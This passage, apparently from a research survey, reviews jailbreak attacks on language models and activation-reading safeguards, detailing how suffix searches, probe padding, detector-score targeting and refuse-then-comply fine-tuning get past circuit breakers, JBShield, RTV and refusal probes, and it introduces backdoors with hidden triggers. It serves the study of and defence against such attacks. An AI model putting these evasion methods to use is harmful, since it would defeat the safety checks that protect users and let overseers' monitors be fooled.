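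The tenfold difference is hard to attribute to the refusal term alone. Huang and colleagues took GCG's 2.5% success rate from the paper that introduced circuit breakers instead of rerunning GCG themselves. They also label the HarmBench attack as the AutoDAN version of IRIS, which has the advantage of starting from handwritten text. On AdvBench, where they ran the attacks themselves, AutoDAN reached 34% without IRIS and 46% with it against the same model. GCG with IRIS reached 74%, but they give no AdvBench figure for GCG without IRIS. Against a Mistral model with circuit breakers, adding IRIS lowered AutoDAN's success rate from 70% to 56%.

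The result still shows that the original evaluation overstated how strong circuit breakers were. 25% is a lower bound for an informed attacker, because nobody had optimised the suffix against circuit breakers.

### When refusals disappear and harmful answers don't follow

IRIS penalises the refusal direction at the last input token. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) asked whether an attack works better when it targets one place in the model or the whole model. They attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat with suffixes that minimise the refusal direction at one token position in one layer, at all positions in one layer, at one position in all layers, or at all positions in all layers. They left out the usual target text, so the suffixes were not explicitly optimised to produce a harmful answer.

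They scored the answers by looking for refusal phrases and by using two classifiers, Llama Guard and the one that comes with HarmBench.

| Method | No refusal phrase | Harmful, by Llama Guard | Harmful, by HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG, ordinary objective | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Suppression at one site | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| Suppression everywhere | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Direct ablation of the direction | 98% | 54% | 62% |

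Suppression everywhere beat suppression at one site when success was measured by counting refusal phrases. Cakar and colleagues suggest that refusal may be spread through the model, or that a broader objective may give the search a more useful gradient. The order reversed under the HarmBench classifier, by which all the suffixes almost always failed. The phrase count was misleading because it scored 39% of answers as successful attacks even when there was no attack, while neither classifier found any harm.

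*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) found a smaller gap of the same kind. A version of GCG that optimised for an activation target removed refusal phrases for 91% of prompts on two small models, but it produced harmful answers for only 27% on Gemma-2-2B and 41% on Qwen3-1.7B. Ordinary GCG produced harmful answers for 14% and 50%, respectively. With 22 prompts per model, the activation version led by three prompts on Gemma and ordinary GCG led by two on Qwen, so neither objective was clearly better.

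When the refusal direction is ablated from every activation in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model often gives a harmful answer. A suffix is less precise because it can disturb the rest of the computation while it weakens the refusal direction, and the model may then give a vague or confused reply. Cakar and colleagues also ran their search for only 200 steps, and it had to find one suffix for many requests. IRIS kept a term for the target answer in its objective, which may explain why a classifier confirmed its successes.

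### Which suffixes work elsewhere

Huang and colleagues found that some suffixes work on many requests, but not why only some do. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied this on a larger scale in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. For each of four open models, they ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried the suffixes on the other requests.

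They measured how far each suffix moved the activations away from the refusal direction, which they call the suffix push:

push = (*a* · *r*) − (*a*<sub>suffix</sub> · *r*)

Here *a* is the activation for the request alone and *a*<sub>suffix</sub> is the activation with the suffix added. Attacks with a stronger push succeeded more often on all four models. A push one standard deviation stronger had about 4 times the odds of success on Llama-3.2-1B and about 35 times the odds on Llama-2-7B. When Ball and colleagues considered several properties together, the push mattered most on every model except Vicuna-13B, where the request's own activation of the refusal direction mattered more.

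When a suffix made for one request was tried on another, the requests' similarity in meaning, such as whether both asked about poisons, explained less than 5% of the variation in success. This fits the idea that a good suffix interferes with refusal in general, largely regardless of the request's subject.

Suffixes from Llama-3.2-1B, which was hard to jailbreak, transferred better to the more vulnerable Qwen-2.5-3B than Qwen's suffixes did to Llama. Huang and colleagues' results look similar. Their suffixes from Llama-3 succeeded at least 82% of the time on Vicuna and two Mistral models, but only 8% of the time on Llama-2.

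To test whether a stronger push causes success or only correlates with it, Ball and colleagues added the push to GCG's objective on Llama-3.2-1B. With the best weight on this term, the share of successful pairs of suffix and request rose from 1.4% to 2.1%, but two of the six weights made the attack worse than ordinary GCG. The push seems to help, but by much less than the correlations might suggest. IRIS, the attack by Huang and colleagues, gained far more on Llama-3-8B. The two results are hard to compare because Ball and colleagues measured the push at one layer and averaged over all suffixes, while Huang and colleagues penalised every layer and counted successes on each suffix's own request.

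Attackers can also use the refusal signal to speed up a search. In *Refusal Before Decoding*, Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) trained probes that could predict from a model's activations, long before the final layer, whether it would refuse. They then used a probe to score AutoDAN's candidate prompts, so for most prompts they ran only the model's first layers. This cut the time per round by up to 72%, with success rates similar to those of the original AutoDAN. The probe was more useful on Qwen-3.6-27B than on models with 3 and 4 billion weights, where the search tended to do equally well without it.

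### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues found their "refusal direction" by comparing harmful instructions with harmless ones. Chat models refuse nearly all of the first group and almost none of the second, so the direction could reflect the harm, the refusal or a mixture of the two. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this and use the name only to describe what the direction does. To tell harm and refusal apart, researchers need cases where only one is present, such as harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

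Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined such cases in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. At the last token of the instruction, activations for harmful instructions grouped apart from those for harmless ones, whether or not the model went on to refuse. At the token that ends the user's turn, activations grouped by whether the model refused. Moving the activations along the harmfulness direction could make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while moving them along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing whether the model treated the instruction as harmful.

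This may settle an older disagreement. Arditi and colleagues found that a suffix suppressed their refusal direction, but they note that a 2023 study by Zou and colleagues found that suffixes left the representation of harmfulness largely unchanged. Both findings can be right if the two groups measured different things.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's judgement that a request is harmful helps to trigger its refusal. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers identified one set of features tied to particular kinds of harm and another tied to refusal in general. Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by about half in both models. Suppressing random features reduced it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama.

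They then measured how much less active the features were when a harmful request was disguised than when the same request was stated plainly.

| Model and outcome of the jailbreak | Fall in refusal features | Fall in harm features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, successful | 73% | 49% |
| Gemma-2-2B, failed | 18% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, successful | 40% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, failed | 10% | 5% |

The successful jailbreaks were requests that a language model had reworded to look innocent. They left most of the harm signal in place in Llama but removed about half of it in Gemma, where they may have weakened the model's judgement of harm as well as its refusal. Yeo and colleagues found GCG ineffective on both models, so the figures don't measure how a gibberish suffix affects the harm features. Zhang and colleagues could still be right to suspect that such suffixes make a model worse at detecting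 harm.

Attacks spread over several messages show a similar pattern. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) studied three methods that lead a model step by step towards a harmful answer, using models with 7 to 9 billion weights. As the conversation went on, the model's activations differed more clearly between harmful and harmless conversations. The direction that separated these conversations had little in common with the one that separated successful attacks from failed ones. So the activations carried more evidence of harm as the attack progressed, even when it succeeded. This may be partly because later messages state the harmful aim more openly. Husieva and Alvarez did not test whether altering the activations would change the answers, so the study doesn't establish a cause.

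Measurements of harmfulness can also pick up which token an instruction ends with. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured a harm direction at the last token of each instruction, the position that Zhao and colleagues identified. In 71 of 75 training runs, the identity of that token explained how strongly an instruction registered along the direction. If harmful instructions in a dataset more often end with a full stop and harmless ones with a question mark, comparing the two groups may pick up punctuation. Evidence from interventions, such as those by Zhao and colleagues and Yeo and colleagues, is less open to this objection than evidence that the two groups' activations differ.

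A single direction may not always control refusal. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that simple steering along a refusal direction becomes less reliable when a model reasons in writing before it answers. But *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) found that a single direction controlled the refusals that the paper's own safety training had added to the reasoning model Qwen3-8B.

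If harm and refusal are partly separate, an attack that suppresses only refusal may leave signs of harm in the model's activations. The detective chatbot could stop declining while its activations still indicate that the question gives away the ending. A detector that reads those activations could then stop the answer. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), a suffix search that targets only the refusal direction can produce prompts that suppress refusals, but JBShield, a defence that reads the model's activations, may still flag them.

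*HARC* fine-tunes a model to couple its harmfulness and refusal directions, both while it reads the request and while it writes the answer. This would make it harder for an attacker to remove the refusal without also removing the recognition of harm.

An attacker who knows about a detector like JBShield would also penalise the detector's score. That makes the search harder, because the model has to represent what the request is about to answer it, and the detector may rely on the same information. The search may still succeed, since successful jailbreaks on Gemma removed about half of the harm signal and still got a harmful answer.

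## Safeguards that read or disrupt internal activations

Some safeguards work on a model's activations instead of its words. Circuit breakers retrain the model so that the activations behind harmful text lead to gibberish. Any-Depth Alignment, JBShield and gated steering leave the weights unchanged and use software that reads the activations and intervenes when they look harmful.

### Retraining a model so that harmful answers fall apart

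Zou and colleagues introduced this method in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). They retrain a chat model and keep a frozen copy of the original for comparison. If *a* is the copy's activation at some point in a text and *a*′ is the activation of the model in training, the training minimises

*L* = *c*<sub>1</sub> · max(0, cos(*a*<sub>harmful</sub>, *a*′<sub>harmful</sub>)) + *c*<sub>2</sub> · ‖*a*<sub>harmless</sub> − *a*′<sub>harmless</sub>‖

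The cosine is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore turns the activations on harmful text away from their old direction, and the second keeps those on harmless text where they were. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the original model produced (1, 0) halfway through a harmful answer. If the retrained model produces (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.8, so training continues to turn the activation away from (1, 0). If it produces (0, 1), the cosine is 0 and there is no penalty.

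Later layers have not learned to continue sensibly from the new activation, so the answer breaks down. A detective chatbot with circuit breakers might start to name the murderer and then trail off into nonsense. The attacker has no special token or threshold to target, and because the breakdown can happen anywhere in the answer, getting the model to begin agreeably should not help the attacker much.

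Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers against an attacker who can set the prompt's embeddings directly, to any values. They reported attack success rates of 15.7% on Mistral-7B and 9.6% on Llama-3-8B. Schwinn and Geisler raised both figures to 100% by making three changes to the same attack (*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, July 2024).

They first replaced the optimiser, because the original attack was very sensitive to step size. The new optimiser uses only the sign of each gradient component, so every number moves by the same amount per step. They also started the search from a meaningful instruction instead of a row of x's. With the x's, the model would produce the target opening and then more x's. These two changes required no extra computing and raised the success rates to 57.2% and 51.7%.

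The third change was to draw an answer after every five steps of the search, 20 for each request, and to count the attack as successful if any of them was harmful. This alone accounts for part of the increase, though a real attacker can also try more than once. If each of 20 answers had an independent 9.6% chance of being harmful, 87% of requests would produce at least one harmful answer. The answers were not independent, however, because they came from successive stages of one search.

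Schwinn and Geisler did no tuning beyond these changes. They read 20 of the answers that the judge model had marked as harmful and found one mistake, on a request where other answers had succeeded anyway. Among 20 that it had marked as harmless, they found three mistakes.

### What an attack on embeddings can show

A customer of a closed service cannot run this embedding-space attack, because the service accepts only text and looks up each token's embedding in a fixed table. The attack produces embeddings that are not in the table, so no text corresponds to them. Someone who has downloaded the weights can feed in any embeddings, but they could also fine-tune the model or remove its refusal direction.

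The attack is still a useful check on other attacks. Every text prompt is also a list of embeddings, so an attacker who can choose any embeddings can do everything a text-only attacker can, and more. If a search over embeddings does worse than a search over text, the embedding search has gone wrong. The result first reported for unlimited embeddings against circuit breakers later failed this check. A single IRIS suffix, made of ordinary tokens, succeeded on 25% of requests to the Llama model, compared with 9.6% for the embedding attack.

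Schwinn and Geisler also reached 100% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B and an older Mistral-7B, none of which had circuit breakers, so the 100% figure does not show that circuit breakers are useless. An attack that succeeds against every model tested cannot rank defences, though it can reveal that an earlier test was too weak. Better evidence about attackers limited to text comes from IRIS and from Nasr and colleagues, who later got past circuit breakers with reinforcement learning.

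These tests also don't show why circuit breakers fail. The training pushes activations away from their original direction on a particular set of harmful texts. An attack may find other activations that the training did not cover and that lead to the same harmful answer, or it may keep the model close to its behaviour on harmless text. In circuit breakers, a single change in the activations serves as judgement, signal and enforcement, so an attack's success rate cannot show which of the three failed.

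### Starting the model's turn again halfway through an answer

Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) used this finding in *Any-Depth Alignment* by reinserting the assistant header later in the answer. The header is the few tokens in a chat template that mark the start of the model's turn. In training, refusals nearly always come straight after it, so reinserting it may make the model react as if it were about to start its answer.

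At regular intervals, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation, including the unfinished answer, and adds the header to the copy. In the simpler version, which needs no training, the model then writes up to 20 tokens in the copy. If these contain a refusal, the software ends the real answer with that refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy.

The other version applies a linear probe to the activations at the inserted header, instead of waiting for the model to generate words there. The probe computes a weighted sum of these activations and stops the answer if the result is too high. The researchers trained it on about 30,000 conversations, two thirds of them harmless, and took a reading every 25 tokens up to 500. It was more than 99.5% accurate on conversations held out of training. Probes that read the last token of the answer instead did consistently worse.

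Zhang, Estornell and colleagues also found that the activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped a good deal immediately after the prompt, but separated clearly at headers inserted later in the answer. This fits the reasoning behind the reset token, that harm is easier to recognise in an answer than in a request.

The prefilled text for the tests came from long harmful answers written by a GPT model that had been fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. The table shows the share of attempts that each safeguard stopped on Gemma-2-9B when the attacker had prefilled 500 tokens, with one column for each of four collections of harmful requests.

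| Safeguard | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Qi and colleagues' deeper training | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is harmful | 99.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 98.7% |
| Granite Guardian, a separate filter | 99.6% | 98.0% | 95.6% | 98.7% |
| Inserted header, model continues | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
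| Inserted header, probe | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

The probe stopped nearly 100% of attempts on all the open models tested, with prefilled text of up to 2,500 tokens, five times the length of the longest answers in its training. Letting the model continue worked well only if the model was already inclined to refuse. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 prefilled tokens, but letting it continue brought the refusal rate back above 95% even with 500. Letting the model continue did poorly on a small DeepSeek reasoning model, although the probe still stopped nearly every attempt. That model's activations evidently distinguished harmful text from harmless text even when it did not refuse.

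Zhang, Estornell and colleagues describe this as the model's own assessment of harm. The probe's accuracy is weaker evidence for that than it may seem, because a probe trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled readings can learn which combinations of topic and wording go with harmful text, even if the model itself never combines them into a judgement. The difference may not matter if the probe is only used to stop an answer.

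The probe almost never raised a false alarm on ordinary tasks in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds however long the answer is, while a separate filter took almost half a second for a 10,000-token answer. The filter and a plain question to the model each stopped nearly as many of the long prefilled answers as the probe did, so speed is a large part of the probe's appeal.

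### Attacks that did not aim at the probe

The researchers also ran GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP, with the probe checking the answer every 25 tokens. The probe cut the average success rate to below 3%. On Gemma-2-9B, the rate fell from more than 50% to 2%, while deeper training did not lower AutoDAN's success rate, which was 94% with the training and 92% without it. An attack counted as successful if no check stopped the answer, even if the answer was harmless, so this scoring did not exaggerate the probe's effectiveness.

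But all four attacks searched for prompts that make the model comply. The main experiments do not include an attack optimised to lower the probe's score, so the figure of under 3% is only a lower bound.

Such an attack would add the probe's score at every check to its objective, much as Zhang and colleagues penalised their reset token at every position. The attacker's prompt would have to influence the score from a distance, because the harmful text comes between the prompt and the inserted header, and the attacker cannot edit that text. But the activations at the header also depend on the prompt. Arditi and colleagues found a suffix that made attention heads attend less to a harmful instruction, and a suffix might also make them attend less to a harmful answer.

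Short answers leave another gap. If the software first checks the detective chatbot after 25 tokens, a reader who asks for a one-word reply gets the murderer's name before any check runs. The provider can close this gap by holding back the text until a check has passed, which adds a short delay.

A detector for diffusion language models gives some idea of what happens when an attacker can see the detector's score. These models fill in a whole answer at once, starting from blank positions and refining them over several rounds. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) built a detector that combines two probes. One reads the activations of the prompt, and the other reads those of the blank answer before any word is generated. On LLaDA-8B, the detector cut the average success rate of nine attacks from 63.3% to 3.3%. With the prompt probe alone, the rate was 11.3%.

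Ordinary PAIR succeeded against the detector 0.56% of the time. Hazimeh and colleagues then gave PAIR's rewriting model the detector's score after each attempt. The success rate rose with the number of rounds, and after nine rounds PAIR had found at least one successful prompt for 11.11% of the harmful goals. Some of the increase comes from counting several attempts per goal. Hazimeh and colleagues did not try a gradient-based attack, which would probably do better.

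### A detector that needs two alarms

JBShield (Shenyi Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reads the activations at the last token of the prompt and computes two scores. The toxic score measures how far the activation has moved from the average harmless request in the direction of harmful ones. The jailbreak score measures how far it has moved from the average harmful request in the direction of requests with a known jailbreak added. JBShield flags a prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. A harmful request without a jailbreak has a high toxic score only, so JBShield does not flag it and relies on the model to refuse.

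JBShield's developers reported an attack success rate of 0% on Llama-3-8B, even against versions of GCG adapted to the detector. According to *Revisiting JBShield*, those versions tried to lower the toxic score and raise the jailbreak score. Raising the jailbreak score was an odd choice because it can only help the detector, which flags a prompt only when both scores are high.

Derya and Sunar, who carried out this re-examination in May 2026, tried several objectives on the same model with 100 requests from HarmBench. Their reported success rates exclude the requests for which the search found no usable suffix. The last column below counts successes over all 100 requests.

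| What the search tried to reduce | Suffixes found | Flagged as toxic | ASR among suffixes found | Successes per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction | 98 | 92.8% | 6.1% | 6 |
| Jailbreak score | 100 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0 |
| Both scores equally | 99 | 72.7% | 13.1% | 13 |
| Toxic score | 94 | 0.0% | 50.0% | 47 |
| Refusal direction and toxic score | 88 | 0.0% | 53.4% | 47 |

When the search targeted only the refusal direction, the model stopped refusing. But 91 of the 98 prompts still had a toxic score above the threshold and all 98 had a high jailbreak score, so JBShield caught almost all of them. Taking the direction from other layers lowered the success rate further, to between 1% and 3%. This fits the evidence that a model's activations can represent a prompt as harmful even when the model doesn't refuse it.

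To evade the detector, an attacker needs to push only one of the two scores, jailbreak or toxic, below its threshold. A search that lowers only the jailbreak score does this within a few steps but gets no harmful answers, presumably because the model still recognises the request and refuses it. Trying to lower both scores also works badly, because token swaps that reduce one tend to raise the other. The better attack is to lower only the toxic score.

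*Revisiting JBShield* concludes that an attack must both suppress refusal and evade the detector, but its counts don't support this very well. Lowering the toxic score alone produced 47 successes per 100 requests, and adding a term for the refusal direction also produced 47. The paper reports a higher percentage for the combined attack because it leaves out the 12 requests for which that attack found no suffix. Yeo and colleagues found that weakening a model's harm features also weakens its refusal features, which may explain why the extra term added so little.

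Recalibrating JBShield with a different number of example prompts shifts its directions and thresholds. When the researchers repeated the combined attack against five recalibrated versions, it succeeded between 43.6% and 64.1% of the time. JBShield can also adjust the model's activations instead of blocking the prompt. The original attack still succeeded 30.7% of the time against this version.

The printed formulas for these attacks appear to contain a sign error. The paper defines the refusal direction as the average activation for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones, but the objective rewards inputs whose activations point along that direction, which should encourage refusal. One of the paper's plots shows harmless prompts on the positive side, so the code may have used the opposite direction. The success rates don't depend on the formula because they come from counting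 answers, but the possible error makes the explanation of why refusal suppression failed less certain.

### A replacement that looks for inconsistency

Derya and Sunar noticed that, at the layer under attack, the activations of their successful prompts fell between those of harmless and harmful requests. By the last layer, these activations had moved back towards those of harmful requests. The activations of ordinary prompts, whether harmless or harmful, stayed closer to those of their own kind at every layer.

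Their new detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), measures how closely the activations align with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens. This gives a list *f* of 15 numbers. The detector then computes how far *f* is from the average *μ* of a group of ordinary prompts:

*d*(*f*) = √((*f* − *μ*)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (*f* − *μ*))

The matrix Σ records how much each number normally varies and which numbers tend to rise and fall together. A height of 1.95 metres is not very unusual, and neither is a weight of 50 kilograms, but the two together are very unusual in one person. The formula assigns a large distance to such combinations. RTV computes a prompt's distance from the harmless group and from the harmful group, and flags the prompt if it is far from both.

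RTV flagged all 164 prompts that the researchers had produced against JBShield when its threshold was set for 5% false alarms, and 81% of them at 1% false alarms. The researchers had not created those prompts to evade RTV, so they next optimised suffixes against it, with full knowledge of its design. The best version of this attack succeeded on 7 of 100 requests and needed about 13 times as many search rounds as the attack on JBShield.

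The 7% figure may be too low. The attack was supposed to move a prompt towards the harmless group, but the printed objective contains a term that gets smaller as the prompt moves away from that group. If the code matches the formula, this term pushed prompts in the wrong direction. The tuning results fit that reading, since the smallest of the five weights tried for the term worked best. If the formula is merely misprinted, the test may be sound, but confirming that would require the code.

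Ordinary jailbreaks also got past RTV more often than the tailored attack did. RTV missed 42% of PAIR prompts and 28% of AutoDAN prompts, while JBShield missed 23% and 3%. These figures measure only detection, and some of the missed prompts may not have produced a harmful answer. JBShield also had the advantage of calibration examples from each attack family, which RTV does not use. But an attacker who knows about RTV can choose PAIR, so a success rate measured only with GCG suffixes cannot be the upper limit on such an attacker's success.

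RTV's developers mention another threat they did not test. Bailey and colleagues had already beaten distance-based detectors by optimising embeddings to produce both a harmful answer and harmless-looking activations. Those detectors read raw activations, whereas RTV measures alignment with the refusal direction, and nobody has established whether this difference protects RTV.

### Steering towards refusal when a probe fires

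JBShield and RTV decide whether to block a prompt. Software can also use a probe's verdict to push the model into refusing. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, built such a gate in September 2026. A linear probe reads the prompt once. If it detects harm, the software adds the refusal direction to the activations at several layers for the whole answer:

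*y*′ = *y* + *α* · *û*

Here *y* is a layer's new contribution to the activations, *û* is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and *α* sets the strength. If the probe doesn't fire, the model runs as usual.

Most of their tests used Falcon-Mamba-7B, which keeps a running summary of earlier tokens and updates it with each new one, whereas most language models look back at the earlier tokens directly. For prompts that told the model to begin with an agreeable phrase, the gate cut the attack success rate from 98.0% to 5.0%. It worked less well against role-play prompts, cutting their success rate from 81.5% to 30.0%.

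Because detection and steering are separate, the researchers could test each one. They ran GCG on Mistral-7B with the steering always on, so that the search would look for suffixes able to overcome it. The resulting suffixes got harmful answers 2.3% of the time.

In the system as designed, where steering depends on the probe, the same adapted suffixes succeeded 15.3% of the time, compared with 3.7% for ordinary GCG suffixes. Ordinary suffixes had succeeded 17.7% of the time with no gate, so the adapted ones removed most of the protection. They lowered the probe's scores, which made the software steer at fewer layers, even though the search wasn't designed to target the probe. Perhaps the suffixes had to counteract the refusal direction to get past the steering, and the probe relied on some of the same activations.

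These rates come from ShieldGemma, a judge model that reads the whole answer. The rates were higher with Llama Guard, which Bosco and Srinivasan attribute to answers that begin by agreeing, as the suffix requires, and then refuse.

Steering on every prompt would avoid the problem with the probe, but it would make the model much less useful. With constant steering, Mistral refused 69% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, up from 11%.

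### How a suffix hides a request from a probe

On Falcon-Mamba, the suffixes made to overcome the steering failed. The probe fired on all 100 prompts, and the attack success rate was 1.0%. Another search directly targeted an earlier version of the probe, which averaged its scores over every token of the prompt. The resulting suffix kept that version from firing on any harmful prompt and raised the success rate from 6.7% to 95.0%.

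Averaging scores across tokens made the probe easy to evade. For example, suppose a 20-token request scores 8 per token on average and the probe fires above 0. Adding 20 tokens that score −24 each lowers the average to −8, so the probe doesn't fire, although the request is unchanged. Even plain padding worked, and the probe fired only 6% of the time when eight harmless sentences followed the request.

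One repair was to move the threshold. Harmless prompts scored about −24, while harmful prompts with the suffix scored about −8, so an alarm at about −18 caught every one of them with 1% false alarms. The other repair was to give more weight to the tokens that look most harmful. If token *t* has score *s<sub>t</sub>*, the new total is

*S* = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *w<sub>t</sub>* · *s<sub>t</sub>*, where *w<sub>t</sub>* = exp(*τs<sub>t</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*τs<sub>j</sub>*)

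The constant *τ* sets how strongly the highest scores dominate. A token that scores −24 gets practically no weight next to one that scores 8. Bosco and Srinivasan ran a new 200-round search against this version and could not lower its score.

The repair relies on the model processing text from left to right, which means a suffix cannot change the activations of the words before it. Adding text before the request or rewording the request can change the request's activations, but the suffix search included neither.

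A result on RWKV-6, which also works with a running summary, suggests that this matters. The model's probe fired on every plain harmful request, but on none of them after researchers wrapped them in a well-known role-play jailbreak that nobody had optimised against the probe. A second probe, trained on Llama-3.1-8B and mapped onto RWKV's activations, also missed the wrapped requests.

### Whether judgement, signal or enforcement fails

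Steering held in the attack on Mistral even though the judgement failed, but it is not a reliable form of enforcement. Bosco and Srinivasan chose the steering strength using 64-token answers. With 256-token answers on Falcon-Mamba, the success rate of the agreeable-opening attacks rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, and only about a tenth of the steered answers were still coherent. No other strength they tried both stopped the attacks and kept the text readable. On Mistral, steering raised the success rate of role-play attacks from 63.5% to 78.0%.

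A provider can avoid these failures by returning a fixed refusal whenever the probe fires, instead of steering the model. This did as well as the gate in Bosco and Srinivasan's comparison. A fixed refusal cannot drift back into compliance, however long the answer would have been, and the prompt can affect it only through the probe.

This may explain why different parts fail in different designs. When a model refuses in its own words, an attacker can suppress the signal and leave the judgement largely intact, as many of the attacks on refusals seem to do. Software that reads the activations directly doesn't depend on a signal from the model. If the software also blocks the answer, an input can affect only the judgement, which is where the attacks on JBShield and on the Falcon-Mamba probe both succeeded.

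A safeguard can fail because it misreads the activations or because the activations no longer show the harm. The Falcon-Mamba suffix caused a misreading, since a different threshold recovered every prompt without any change to the model. The role-play jailbreak on RWKV looks more like the second kind of failure because two separately trained probes missed it, although both were linear and might share a weakness. If the activations no longer show the harm, a new threshold would not be enough, and the defender would have to look for evidence elsewhere, for example in the answer, as Any-Depth Alignment does.

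A probe can also appear accurate while detecting the wrong thing. On Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on plain harmful and harmless prompts flagged every harmful request inside a jailbreak template, but it also flagged every harmless request inside the same template, because it was detecting the template. After the researchers added harmless requests in templates to the training data, the probe stopped flagging such requests and still caught all the harmful ones. On Zamba2-7B, which combines two kinds of architecture, the same fix worked for a probe in one type of layer and failed completely in the other.

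## Attackers who can fine-tune the model

Most of the attacks so far leave the model unchanged and rely on an input that its safeguards miss. An attacker who can fine-tune the model changes the safety behaviour itself, and may then need no special input. This can take very little training. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites an experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples undid the safety training for less than $0.20.

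An attacker's gain from fine-tuning depends on who runs the model afterwards. A fine-tuning service keeps the customer's model on the provider's machines, so the provider can screen the training examples and still controls any filter, probe or token check. A bookshop that fine-tunes the detective chatbot this way might train it never to emit SPOILER, but the publisher can still run a filter on the answers. Someone who has downloaded the weights can remove every filter, probe and token check. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that Any-Depth Alignment can be removed in this way, and they recommend it only where the operator controls the system.

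### Harmless examples that undo refusals

Because fine-tuning services screen training data, attackers look for examples that pass as harmless. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) describes the typical constraints. The attacker has no access to the model's weights, must get past the provider's moderation and pays per token ($25 per million for GPT-4o).

*No, of course I can!* (Kazdan, Yu et al., 2025) found that earlier fine-tuning attacks with harmless data changed little beyond the first few tokens of an answer. They made the model less likely to open with a refusal, and its shallow safety training did little to stop it after that. Two simple defences worked well against these attacks. Having the original model write the first 15 tokens before the fine-tuned model continues cut their success by 71% on average. Starting every answer to a harmful request with an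 apology cut it by 81%, but this defence needs a perfect detector of harmful requests, so the researchers added the apologies by hand.

They then built an attack that goes deeper. They split the probability of a harmful answer into two parts:

*P*(harm) = *P*(harm | refusal) · *P*(refusal) + *P*(harm | no refusal) · *P*(no refusal)

Earlier attacks lowered *P*(refusal). The new attack leaves *P*(refusal) high but raises *P*(harm | refusal), the probability of a harmful answer given a refusal, so the model refuses and then answers anyway. The table shows the difference on Llama-3-8B.

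| Model | Opens with a refusal | Harmful after a refusal | Harmful after another opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.7% | 3.7% | 87.0% |
| After an earlier attack | 13.0% | 3.0% | 86.3% |
| After the deeper attack | 85.7% | 65.0% | 87.3% |

Both attacks produced harmful answers 56% of the time overall. The columns don't combine to exactly that figure because the researchers measured the last two by forcing the opening. A defence that forces the model to open with a refusal gives the deeper attack the opening it was trained on, and raised its success rate on this model from 56% to 65%. Across several open models, the deeper attack succeeded 29% to 74% of the time against forced apologies and 29% to 60% against openings from the original model. It still succeeded 31% to 47% of the time when Llama Guard filtered the answers, probably because the opening refusal made the filter more likely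 to classify the answer as harmless.

The deeper attack leaves the refusal in place as a signal but breaks its enforcement, because the model no longer stops there.

The attack also worked on two commercial models from 2024. GPT-4o gave harmful answers 57% of the time, up from 8.6%, and Claude 3 Haiku did so 72% of the time, up from 1.3%. The earlier harmless-data attacks did not make GPT-4o more harmful, and OpenAI blocked a dataset of openly harmful examples. OpenAI paid Kazdan and colleagues a bounty for reporting the problem.

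*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes other ways past a provider's checks. Halawi and colleagues disguised harmful training data for GPT-4 and got it past four layers of defence: data screening, added safety examples, a safety test of the finished model and a filter on its answers. In tests on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, training data with a very small share of harmful examples got past moderation and pushed harmfulness scores close to the maximum. An attacker can also exploit a fine-tuning service without ever using the fine-tuned model, by taking the training loss it reports as a score for optimising prompt injections. The loss reveals some of the information that providers withhold when they hide token probabilities.

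### Backdoors that survive retraining

Companies often build on models that someone else has fine-tuned. Such a model may contain a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input includes a secret trigger, so ordinary safety tests miss it. The usual remedy is to train the model again on examples of refusals.

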